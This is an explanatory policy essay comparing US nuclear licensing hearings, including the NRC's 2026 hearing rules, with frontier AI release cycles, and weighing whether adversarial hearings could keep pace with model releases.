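# Whether adversarial licensing hearings can keep pace with frontier AI release cycles

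## What an adversarial licensing hearing is and how frontier models are released

In an adversarial hearing, opposing parties present evidence and answer each other, and a neutral decision-maker rules and gives reasons. Courts work this way, and so do some agencies that license dangerous technology. The most commonly cited example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. When a company applies to build a reactor, people who live nearby can request a hearing and try to show that the application is deficient.

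Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. No country is known to hold adversarial licensing hearings on them, and doubts about doing so usually concern speed. Contested nuclear hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The AI release cycle, meaning the time between one model release and the next by the same developer, is a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Whether hearings could keep pace depends on what happens in them and when in a model's life they could be held.

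### A contested nuclear hearing

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to offer a hearing to people whose interests a licence may affect. The agency publishes a notice of each reactor application, and challengers ordinarily have 60 days to file a petition, as the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* explains. To contest the application as a party, called an intervenor, a person or group needs standing and at least one admissible contention.

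To have standing, a petitioner must show that the licence could cause them harm that a favourable decision would probably remedy. Righetti, Lewis and colleagues write in *Just Nuclear* that in certain reactor cases the NRC presumes standing for anyone who lives within about 50 miles of the site, because a release of radioactive material could realistically reach them. An organisation can rely on the standing of a named member, and the state or county where the reactor will sit has standing automatically. These rules don't carry over easily to AI. A model has no equivalent of the 50-mile radius, and a rule that admitted everyone it might affect would admit nearly everyone, so a legislature would have to write a different test.

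A contention is a specific, supported claim that the application is deficient. *Rules of General Applicability*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the petitioner to state the issue, explain its basis, cite the supporting facts or expert opinion, and identify either the disputed passages of the application or legally required content that it omits. The issue must also be material to a finding the NRC must make before granting the licence.

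This filter is strict. Opponents of the restart of the Palisades reactor in Michigan proved standing but got no hearing, because two of the three judges found their contentions inadmissible, calling them "general" and "speculative", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Three-judge panel rejects challenge to Palisades restart*. Righetti and colleagues describe a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2024. Environmental groups had accused a company of misstating in its application how it would contract for nuclear waste. The NRC disagreed and added that the point was immaterial, since the licensing question was whether the company could run its storage facility safely. The court upheld the NRC.

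Once the judges admit a contention, the eCFR's *General discovery* gives each party 30 days to name the experts it relies on and to hand over or list every document it holds that is relevant to the contention, whether or not the document helps its case. Each disclosure must come with a sworn statement that it is complete, and the parties must update it monthly. A party that keeps failing to disclose without excuse risks sanctions, which for an applicant can include dismissal of the application. Intervenors ordinarily get no other discovery, such as depositions or written questions to the company.

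In a nuclear licensing hearing, the judges can order disclosure of certain protected security information to a participant who needs it and has passed an FBI records check and a background check, and they can attach a nondisclosure order. An AI developer would have similar worries about disclosing model weights, or test results that could also serve as instructions for misuse. The nuclear rules suggest that a hearing can still be held when access to the evidence is restricted.

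The eCFR's *Simplified Hearing Procedures for NRC Adjudications* sets out the procedure for most licence cases. Each side files written testimony and then a written rebuttal. At the oral hearing, only the judges question the witnesses. The parties may submit questions in confidence, and the judges decide whether to ask them. A party that wants to cross-examine a witness itself must file a plan, and the judges allow cross-examination only where they think an adequate record requires it. In reactor cases, full trial procedure is reserved for disputes that depend on a past event and the credibility of an eyewitness, or on somebody's motive or intent. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) justifies limiting trial procedure by the agency's experience with licences for nuclear materials, where it was seldom essential to an adequate record and too often led to "protracted, costly proceedings".

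A licensing board, normally made up of one lawyer and two technical experts, decides the case. The NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities* traces this mix to the Atomic Energy Act. The judges are NRC employees, but federal law and agency policy protect their independence. They work separately from the NRC staff, the specialists who conduct the agency's technical review and may join the hearing as a party. The board must decide in writing, give reasons on every material issue, and rely only on the record, which in practice means evidence that all the parties had a chance to answer. The losing side can appeal to the Commission and then to the federal courts. Some licensing systems also have a rule of issue finality, under which a question settled in one approval may not be reopened in later ones without special cause.

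A hearing is suspensive if the licensed activity may not begin until the hearing ends. Nuclear law has both suspensive and non-suspensive hearings. For many smaller licences, the staff's approval takes effect immediately, even while a hearing is pending, and an objector who wants to stop the activity must apply for a stay. The eCFR rules make an exception for applications to build or operate a reactor.

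The pace of AI releases is mainly an argument against hearings that block release until they finish and have no firm end date. One possible remedy is a time-limited challenge, an objection procedure with a fixed filing window and decision date. It needs a default rule for whether release goes ahead or stays blocked if the deadline passes without a decision. The NRC has moved towards firmer dates with a rule of October 2026 that sets completion schedules for new contested cases.

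Four functions of the contested hearing matter for any comparison with AI, and they give a test for every shortened form of it:

- It brings in a party with a motive to find fault. The agency's staff may be diligent, but an intervenor gains something when the application turns out to be wrong.
- It compels disclosure, under oath and with penalties, of documents the applicant might prefer to keep.
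- It exposes the applicant's experts to questions that they did not choose and have to answer on the record.
- It ends in a reasoned decision by someone neutral, which the loser can read and appeal.

NRC hearings fall short of the ideal on some of these. The judges decide whether to put an intervenor's questions to the company's engineers, and the neutral decision-makers are paid by the licensing agency. Righetti and colleagues add that individuals, and even governments, may struggle to raise a proper contention without substantial technical expertise. A right to intervene is worth little to people who cannot pay for an expert. The same would be true in AI, where developers hold much of the relevant expertise.

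### Procedures that resemble it

The NRC also holds hearings that nobody has requested. Congress created these mandatory, or "uncontested", hearings in 1957, when a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power and did most of its licensing in private. For a long time, the NRC used them to check its staff's completed review. The public could watch and send in written comments.

In June 2026 the NRC moved the mandatory hearing from the end of the licensing process to near the start. Under the Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the staff will hold it about 30 days after they accept a complete application for review. A facilitator runs the hearing instead of a judge. The applicant may speak for up to 30 minutes, and members of the public then have up to three hours for questions and comments, with a limit of five minutes per turn.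 The staff accept written comments for two more weeks and consider all the comments in their review, but the hearing does not lead to a ruling.

The right to a contested hearing is unchanged. A companion rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on 15 May. According to an NRC press release (2026), the rule clarifies that "hearings" in the agency's regulations means contested hearings.

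The NRC could do this because the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing without defining one. If an AI statute did the same, the hearing could end up as an evening of public comment, which does not reliably perform any of the four functions.

Anyone can submit a public comment without having to show standing, and a commenter may well know something the agency does not. But a commenter cannot obtain the applicant's documents or have its experts questioned, and no neutral judge has to rule on what the commenter says. The NRC allows something similar in contested cases, where a person who is not a party can, with the judges' permission, make a "limited appearance" to state a position but take no further part.

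An access window is a period before release in which government or evaluators may test a model, but outsiders have no right to contest it. It goes further than a nuclear hearing in one respect, because testers can work with the model itself and may find faults that no document mentions. But the testers are not the developer's opponents, and if the two disagree, they don't exchange evidence in public and no judge settles the dispute.

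A third-party audit comes closer, because an outside firm or institute examines the developer's claims and reports its conclusions. In a voluntary audit, however, the developer usually chooses the auditor, and the two agree on what the auditor may see. Without legal power, even an independent and strict auditor cannot force the company to produce a document, and the company can release the model whatever the audit concludes.

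### How a frontier model reaches the public

A developer first trains a neural network on very large amounts of text, code and other data, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The developer then turns the model into a usable product by training it further, which includes showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for completing tasks, and teaching it to refuse some requests. This produces a series of versions, and the version being tested in a given week may not be the one released to the public.

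Employees often start using a promising version of a model long before release, to write code or help with research. Testing overlaps with that internal use. The developer's teams, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do in dangerous areas such as hacking or biology and try to get around its safeguards. A limited release to selected customers or partners may follow.

General release means opening the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have copied. After release, the developer may change the filters around the model, connect it to new tools or retrain it, sometimes without changing the product's name. It may also sell several versions at once. A model family is a group of models similar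 enough in design, capability and safeguards to share one approval, if a licensing system allowed that.

This sequence creates two difficulties for a hearing apart from speed. The first is choosing which stage to suspend. If a hearing suspends only general release, the developer can keep using the model internally, so risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights, are already present while the judges deliberate.

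The other difference is what the hearing examines. A reactor application describes a particular design at a particular site. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and on the tools and systems around it, and describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature. A licensing rule would therefore have to specify which version, safeguards and tools the approval covers, and how much the developer may change before it has to return for another review.

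An intervenor also needs a text to attack. Developers write several kinds of document that could serve:

- A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models and deciding whether to release them.
- A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, test results, limitations and safeguards.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
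- A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risks from all its models together.

The safety case is probably the nearest equivalent to a nuclear licence application, because it commits the developer to a conclusion and to the steps that lead there, and an opponent can dispute any step. In a system card, a developer can report many test results without arguing that they add up to acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted such documentation unevenly and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also see no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI, which would leave a board of technical judges with fewer settled standards than their nuclear counterparts have.

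As of December 2026, a developer in the United States may release a frontier model without a licence from any government body, and the June 2026 executive order on AI did not change that. At the NRC, a contention must bear on a finding that the agency has to make before it can approve an application. No agency yet has to make such a finding for a frontier model, and there is no application for an intervenor to contest. A law that created AI hearings would first have to require an application and define the findings needed to approve it.

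## How long nuclear hearings take and which steps use the time

A contested nuclear case can last for years even when the judges hear witnesses for only a day or two. In recent US cases, much of the time has been spent waiting for the regulator's staff to finish reviewing the application. Some older cases had very long hearings, and in two well-known ones a finished reactor stood idle during the dispute.

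### Four contested cases

Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor was one of the longest nuclear hearings anywhere. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned power company, applied in 1981 to build the reactor on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry, led by the barrister Sir Frank Layfield, opened in January 1983 and sat for 340 days before closing in March 1985. Layfield then took almost as long to write his report, which he finished at the end of 1986. It recommended approval, and the government consented in March 1987. Neither the hearing nor the report had a deadline, and the inquiry examined the reactor's economic case as well as its safety.

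The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire applied for construction permits in 1973, received them in 1976 and finished the first reactor in 1986. They did not get a full-power licence until March 1990. The main dispute was over evacuation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC began requiring an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. Part of Seabrook's zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor refused to take part in the planning.

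The owner of the Shoreham reactor on Long Island applied for a construction permit in 1968 and got it in 1973, after a contested hearing. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that residents could not safely evacuate the surrounding area, and the county and New York State opposed the operating licence. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

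In both American cases, the opponents included governments whose help with evacuation planning was important for getting a licence under the NRC's rules. A deadline for the judges would not have produced an evacuation plan. The NRC dealt with the problem in 1987 by changing its licensing requirements so that it could accept a company's own plan where local governments would not cooperate.

A case begun after the NRC's 2004 reforms went quite differently. Progress Energy applied in July 2008 to build two reactors in Levy County, Florida. Three campaign groups and political parties objected, and the licensing board admitted contentions in July 2009. The board then waited until April 2012 for the NRC staff to complete the environmental impact statement. The oral hearing, on damage to groundwater and wetlands, lasted two days that autumn, and the board ruled for the company in March 2013. But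 a court ruling about nuclear waste stopped all final reactor licensing for two years, and engineers had to correct a fault in the reactor design. The NRC issued the licences only in October 2016, and the company never built the plant.

Testimony at Levy County took two days out of the eight years, and the period from the environmental statement to the board's decision took only 11 months.

### The steps under the old timetable

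The long wait at Levy County followed from the order in which the NRC did things. Until December 2026, a typical contested case went through these steps:

1. The NRC accepted the application for review and published a notice. Opponents ordinarily had 60 days to petition for a hearing and submit contentions.
2. The applicant and the NRC staff had 25 days to answer, and the petitioner had seven days to reply.
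3. The licensing board had 45 days to decide who had standing and which contentions to admit.
4. If the board admitted a contention, the parties began disclosing documents. The evidentiary hearing then usually waited until the staff had completed their review.
5. The parties filed written testimony and rebuttals, the board held an oral hearing, and it issued an initial decision.
6. A losing party had 25 days to ask the Commission, the NRC's governing body, for review.

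The first three steps take a total of 137 days, or about four and a half months. During that time, the parties argue about whether to hold a hearing and what it should cover, and no judge weighs the evidence on safety.

The NRC's "model milestones", a standard timetable in an appendix to its hearing rules, set a target of about nine months for the fifth step. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, the NRC conceded in its 2026 rule that the hearing phase had taken substantially longer on average.

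The milestones were not binding. A copy of the appendix published by CustomsMobile lists what a board should weigh when it sets a schedule, including the number of contentions, their complexity and the staff's own timetable. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), its March proposal for new hearing rules, the NRC also acknowledges that it had often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of a reactor application and the lawyers' commitments in other cases.

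The fourth step had no fixed length because it depended on the staff. At Levy County it took nearly three years. A hearing held too early might examine an application that the company later changed, or miss a problem that the staff had yet to find. The NRC notes that parties frequently file new or amended contentions during a case for these reasons. But waiting meant that the hearing began only when the rest of the work was nearly over, so any time it took came at the end.

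The NRC had tried to speed up hearings before, with the 2004 rule that limited trial procedure. It expected a wave of applications then, as it does now. But simpler procedure shortens only the time the parties spend litigating, so the rule could not have done much about a three-year wait for an environmental statement.

### How much delay the hearings cause

The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), calls the NRC's old hearing system formalistic, lengthy and costly even after the 2004 reforms, and argues that some cases have turned into protracted litigation over matters with little effect on public health, safety or the environment. When the NRC announced the proposal, it said its adjudications had historically run well past 12 to 18 months.

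That is strong evidence that the cases were long, but weaker evidence that they delayed reactors, since a case can stay open for years while the applicant waits for something else. The delay a hearing causes is the difference between when the NRC issued the licence and when it could have done so without the hearing. At Levy County the hearing probably caused no delay, because the board finished more than three years before the other obstacles were cleared. The court ruling on waste came from litigation by states and environmental groups, but it concerned a general NRC rule and halted uncontested applications too.

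The licence renewal for the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts is a better example for the critics. The owner applied in January 2006, and the NRC staff completed their main safety and environmental reviews in 2007. A local group, Pilgrim Watch, continued to litigate, and the NRC did not renew the licence until May 2012. The hearing process seems to account for most of the time between the staff's reviews and the renewal. The plant kept running throughout under its original licence, which was valid until June 2012.

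Construction has caused much longer delays than that. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, after a review of about four years. The owners planned to have them running in 2016 and 2017, but they entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, roughly seven years late. All of that delay came after licensing. Construction also held up Seabrook and Shoreham, but those two cases show that a licence dispute can keep a completed plant from operating, when a delay is most expensive.

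There are also few hearings. According to Gayed, the NRC expects opponents to request hearings in about 15 proceedings a year, expects to grant about 60% of the requests, and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The NRC can approve many reactor licence amendments while a hearing is still pending. Hearings can therefore delay licences only in a minority of cases.

Under the old rules, when an admitted contention went to a suspensive hearing, the hearing phase started after the staff had finished and had a target length of nine months. If nothing else was late, the applicant would wait at least that long for the judges, and usually longer. Orrick's complaint about immaterial issues is harder to accept for these cases, since the materiality test should have kept such issues out. It applies better to the months that parties spent arguing over contentions that the board then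 rejected.

Hearings cost money as well as time. Gayed cites the NRC's estimate that applicants, petitioners and the agency together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or about $4 million for each of the 15 expected proceedings. An applicant spends an average of 3,925 hours on each proceeding. The expense is modest for a company building a reactor, but a local group has to raise its share from donations.

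### The deadlines of 2024 and 2025

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, sets deadlines for certain applications to build and operate a reactor of an already approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. According to the NRC's summary, the agency must complete its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting such an application, finish any public hearing within two years, and make a final decision within 25 months.

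Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is stricter and applies more widely. It gives the NRC 18 months to make a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. It also directs the agency to streamline its public hearings and replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines.

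According to the NRC, the milestones in its old hearing procedure added up to more time than the order allowed in most cases, by a significant margin. An 18-month staff review followed by a nine-month hearing phase takes 27 months, which is nine months longer than the order allows and two months longer than the ADVANCE Act allows. To meet these limits, the agency could either shorten the hearing to almost nothing or hold it during the staff's review, and it mainly chose the second option.

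### The NRC's proposal of March 2026

The NRC published its proposed rule on 3 March 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It aimed to complete most adjudications within about 8 to 14 months, and some faster. In a summary on its website, the NRC stressed that licensing boards would continue to preside.

The central change was to start the evidentiary hearing as soon as practicable after the board admitted a contention, so the judges and the staff would work at the same time. But the staff might discover something, or the company might amend its application, after the hearing had ended. The NRC's schedule therefore left room for a full hearing on the first contentions and a second full hearing on any that arose later, both within the 18-month or 12-month limit.

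The first round would end on a record closure date. The NRC would calculate this date for each type of case by assuming that a hearing began immediately after a contention was admitted, and would print it in the initial public notice. After that date, a party could raise a new issue only by meeting the agency's stricter test for reopening a closed record, so that only critical issues got in.

The proposal also covered last-minute filings. For some licences, the Atomic Energy Act bars the NRC from acting while a hearing request is pending, so an opponent could delay a decision by filing a new challenge just before it. Under the proposal, a late challenge would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness. The opponent would have to file within 30 days of learning new and materially different information. Until the board accepted the challenge, anyone who wanted to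 stop the licence would need a stay, which the NRC grants only if the harm would be irreparable, imminent, certain and great, or if the case is virtually certain to succeed.

The filing periods would depend on the type of application:

| Application | Contentions due after notice | Answers due after contentions |
|---|---|---|
| New power reactor without a pre-approved design, or a nuclear fuel facility | 60 days | 25 days |
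| Licence renewal, most amendments, or a new reactor with a pre-approved design | 45 days | 25 days |
| "Highly expedited" case | 30 days | 20 days |
| Transfer of a licence to a new owner | 20 days | 20 days |

The highly expedited group started with two kinds of routine amendment. One lets a plant raise its power slightly because it can measure its output more precisely, and the staff review it in six months. The other adopts standard technical wording and takes seven months to review. The Commission could add other types of application without writing a new rule, and the NRC mentioned small, mass-produced reactors as a possibility. The NRC thus tied the speed of the hearing to how much of the application was new.

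A separate, faster procedure would settle standing. Most petitioners would have 30 days to file, the other side ten days to answer, the petitioner seven days to reply, and the board 20 days to rule, for a total of 67 days. The board would not consider the contentions of anyone it found to lack standing, which would save the judges and the parties some work.

The most demanding change for opponents concerned the first exchange of papers. Under the old system, the parties argued at this stage about whether an issue deserved a hearing and left most of the evidence for later. The NRC now wanted the applicant to answer each contention on its merits at this stage, with documents and sworn statements from experts. The petitioner could then respond with further evidence, but would still have only seven days. The NRC argued that this added little work, because petitioners already had to support their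 contentions and experts often helped with the early filings. That may be right for a well-funded group, but a small group might need most of the seven days just to get its expert to read the applicant's evidence.

Extensions would become rare. A party would have to show an extraordinary event outside its control, such as illness or severe weather. If the extension could delay the whole case past the staff's planned date for finishing their review, the party would have to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". The NRC's example is a case in which a board allowed extra time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security information was unavailable. Judges would face a similar limit on extending their own deadlines, and needing oral argument or another round of briefs would not excuse a late ruling.

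The NRC also proposed that every organisation appear through a lawyer. Individuals could still represent themselves, but companies, associations and state and local governments could no longer send an officer or member who was not an attorney. The agency reasoned that non-lawyers had often misunderstood its procedures, filed papers that the rules did not permit and failed to state their claims clearly, and that the new timetable left little time to correct these mistakes. The change would have affected opponents considerably, because a community group that could previously send its best-informed member would have had to hire a lawyer.

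One of two smaller changes would end the board's discretion to admit a party that lacked standing. The NRC found that boards had used this power only twice since 2004, once without practical effect and once in a ruling that the Commission overturned. The other change would require a petitioner to name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the application left something out or got something wrong.

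### What the final rule changed

The NRC adopted the final rule on 30 October 2026 and published it on 3 November. It applies to hearings that the agency announces on or after 3 December. Gayed reports that the NRC received 33 comment submissions on the proposal and made concessions to petitioners. It dropped the separate procedure for standing and the requirement that petitioners present more of their evidence at the start, and it added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines. He thinks these changes weaken the argument that the rule shuts petitioners out, and so make the rule more likely to survive a court challenge.

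The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, supported the deadlines in its *NIA Public Comments*. It asked the Commission to go further by telling its licensing boards to apply the standing and admissibility rules strictly to contentions filed after the record closure date. According to Gayed, the final rule does not change the test for standing or raise the standard for admitting a contention.

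Gayed writes that the final rule still lets non-lawyers represent themselves. The proposed requirement for lawyers would have let individuals do that too, so it is unclear from his description whether a community group can still send a member who is not a lawyer.

The rule sorts cases into three tracks. Standard covers the most complex applications, such as a new reactor without a pre-approved design. Focused covers most renewals and amendments, and Expedited covers some increases in a plant's power and other simple cases. Every hearing notice must give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", which is 262 days after the notice on the Standard track, 217 days on the Focused track and between 147 and 162 days on the Expedited track. The first two totals can be broken down into steps and compared with the old timetable:

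| Step | Old timetable | Standard track | Focused track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition and contentions | 60 days | 60 days | 45 days |
| Answers | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days |
| Reply | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Ruling on contentions | 45 days | 35 days | 30 days |
| Wait for staff review | Usually until complete | Normally none | Normally none |
| Hearing and initial decision | About 9 months, often longer | 135 days | 110 days |
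| Total | About 13 months plus the wait | 262 days | 217 days |

Removing the wait saves the most time in a big case. The hearing phase falls from nine months to four and a half, while the steps before it barely change on the Standard track. The NRC's announcement, as carried by Newsroom America, gives about a year for most cases and about six months for the simplest. These figures are longer than the completion dates, presumably because they allow for appeals. A board's decision ordinarily takes effect at once, so an applicant that wins can receive the licence before an appeal is finished.

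The hearing can start later if the staff cannot yet take a position on the contention, or if a party intends to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a hearing. The first exception could bring back some of the old delay, since the staff are likely to need more time on difficult contentions.

Some of the speed comes from weakening what makes a contested hearing useful. Gayed notes that the rule no longer requires an oral hearing by default, and a board that decides on paper does not ask the company's engineers unexpected questions. The rule also ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file and generally exempts internal text and voice messages from disclosure. An opponent might find doubts in employees' messages that never reached the application. The board must still give a reasoned decision on each contention that goes to a hearing.

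The law firm Morgan Lewis predicts on its nuclear regulation blog, *Up & Atom*, that the parties will have to work harder early in a case and will get shorter and more predictable hearings in return. According to Gayed, the NRC expects an applicant's work to fall from 3,925 hours per proceeding to 3,025, and total annual spending to fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million.

Nobody yet knows whether boards will keep to these dates, because the rule took effect only this month. The earliest possible completion date is the end of April 2027 on the Expedited track and late August 2027 on the Standard track. The old milestones also looked reasonable on paper, though they lacked the new rule's limits on extensions.

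If the dates hold, a hearing will cause little or no delay for most reactor applicants, because the Standard track's 262 days fit within an 18-month review. A developer that releases a model every few months has no review of that length for a hearing to run alongside. Even the five-month Expedited track could last longer than the interval between two models. Hearing the evidence faster would not be enough, because 127 of the Standard track's 262 days pass before the evidentiary hearing begins.

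## The argument that models are released too fast for hearings

The argument that the pace of AI releases rules out licensing hearings has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers replace frontier models within months.
2. An adversarial hearing takes longer than that.
3. The hearing is suspensive, so the developer has to hold the model back until it ends.
4. Every release needs its own hearing.
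5. Therefore, either approval arrives when the model is obsolete, or releases stop.

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that arises when technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped popularise the term with a 2011 book of essays he edited with two colleagues.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the same problem in AI licensing, although they consider licensing good policy. They expect the ordinary American procedure for writing regulations to be too slow. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final text can take 90 more. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs a separate clearance, which they estimate can take up to 208 days.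 They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps.

Those delays limit how fast an agency can change its rules, but one set of rules can cover many models. A hearing applies the rules to a particular application, so hearings have to keep up with the releases themselves, which is harder. Even so, some who think policymaking is too slow still support a government veto. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, complains that policymaking was "built for a slower world" but also asks for a law that would let the government block dangerous deployments.

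### How often developers release models

Release dates for three developers support the first premise, at least for the newest model in each product line. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each Claude model. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, that date is exactly a year after release, and the other 2026 Claude release dates in the table below are estimated by assuming the same gap. The Gemini dates come from Google's changelog for software developers and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The 2025 dates for Claude and OpenAI models come from the models' version names and can be a few weeks earlier than the public release. The dates for OpenAI's two security models come from its *Changelog*.

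| Product line | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4 (14 May 2025), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (1 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 83, 88, 96, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 |
| Gemini flagship | 3 Pro preview (18 Nov 2025), 3.1 Pro preview (19 Feb 2026), 4 Argon (13 Oct) | 93, 236 |
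| Gemini Flash | 3.5 (19 May 2026), 3.6 (21 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug), 3.8 (2 Sep) | 63, 23, 20 |
| Gemini 4 | Argon (13 Oct 2026), Carbon (10 Nov), Hydrogen (12 Nov), Neon (18 Nov) | 28, 2, 6 |
| OpenAI general models | o3 (16 Apr 2025), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov) | 113, 98 |
| OpenAI security models | GPT-5.6 Cyber (7 Aug 2026), GPT-6 Cyber (5 Nov) | 90 |

Almost every interval between releases is under four months. The exception is the 236 days between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, and Google released four cheaper Flash models in between. The earlier gap between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was nearly as long, at seven months (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, with another version in between.

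The pace looks faster still when all of a developer's product lines are counted. Anthropic made 12 Claude models generally available between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or one every 25 days on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 in a year, with at least six version numbers in between, which averages out to a new one every 53 days or less. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The four Gemini 4 models reached general release within 36 days of each other, so Artificial Analysis was presumably counting from an earlier, limited release of Argon.

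### How long models stay in use

Developers usually keep offering an old model for a while after releasing a new one. They replace it quickly in consumer apps but give companies that have built software on it through its API, the interface for programmers, more time to switch.

OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after releasing it, and removed GPT-5.1 in March, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026). Both are still available through the API. OpenAI normally gives API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it reserves the right to retire one sooner for safety or legal compliance reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice.

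| Model | Where | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | API | 16 months (ends 11 December 2026) |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | 4 months |
| GPT-5.1 | API | Over 16 months (ends 1 April 2027) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | 14 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | API | 111 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | API | 56 days |

Google's short figures need context because Gemini 3 Pro was a preview, and developers generally feel free to withdraw previews early. Gemini 3.7 Flash was a full release, but after 56 days Google began automatically redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google Cloud still listed 3.7 Flash as available to business customers in mid-November. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app within weeks.

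The claim that models are "replaced within months" is true of the newest model and of the consumer apps, but most of these models remained available to business customers for a year or more, and published weights have no retirement date.

### Hearing length, suspension and the unit of approval

The second premise holds for every current nuclear timetable. The NRC aimed for 8 to 14 months in most cases when it proposed its new rule, and the shortest track it adopted takes 147 days. If the hearing notice for Fable 5 had appeared on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released the model, judges on the shortest track would have ruled by 3 November. That is two months after Fable 5.1 came out and six days before Fable 5.2. On the Standard track, they would have until 26 February 2027.

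However, Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. If the company could sell the model during the hearing, even the February decision would come at least three months before the model was retired. The decision looks far too late only if sales must wait for it, and nuclear law already has hearings that do not hold up the licensed activity. The drawback is that the public would use the model before the judges had ruled on it, and if a model's weights had been published, no ruling could recall them.

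A legislature could also start the hearing earlier. Mark and Scher suggest requiring developers to make a safety case before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies notify the government before large training runs and eventually get approval for them. Training takes months, and a hearing could run alongside it, much as the NRC now holds its hearings during the staff's review. According to 9to5Google (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late July that the company was training Gemini 4. The first Gemini 4 model reached general release less than three months later. That was enough time for a 45-day hearing but not for an eight-month one.

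An early hearing would lack important evidence. Belfield himself notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. During training, an intervenor could challenge the developer's security or testing plans, but not the results of tests that had not yet been run.

A licensing law would have to define what counts as a new application, and so what needs a separate hearing. When Belfield wrote his proposal in 2024, he expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, and "only once or twice a year". He also wanted regulators to eventually decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. A developer can build several products on one large training run, so requiring a hearing for each run would produce far fewer hearings than requiring one for each release. The fourth premise, about separate hearings, is the weakest of the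 four because nothing about the technology requires it.

### The arithmetic

Three quantities determine how badly a hearing fits the release cycle:

- *T*, the release interval, is the time between one application and the next from the same developer.
- *H*, the hearing length, is the time from application to decision.
- *L*, the useful life, is the time from the day a model is ready until it no longer matters much whether anyone may use it.

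If a developer files an application every *T* months and each takes *H* months, an average of *H*/*T* cases will be open at any time (Little's law). If a panel of judges hears one case at a time, the regulator needs about *H*/*T* panels for that developer. If a model is useful for *L* months, a hearing that blocks its release until the decision uses up *H*/*L* of that time, and the decision is still relevant only if *H* is shorter than *L*.

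If a hearing takes eight months, a developer releases a model every two months, and each model has a useful life of six months, the regulator needs four panels (8/2) to keep up. No queue then builds up, but each decision arrives two months after the model's useful life has ended. More panels would not fix this delay, because they would let the regulator hear more cases at once without shortening any of them.

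With too few panels, the queue also grows. A single panel would decide three cases in two years while the developer filed 12, leaving nine models waiting. Releases might then "stop" because the developer would have to give up on most of its applications.

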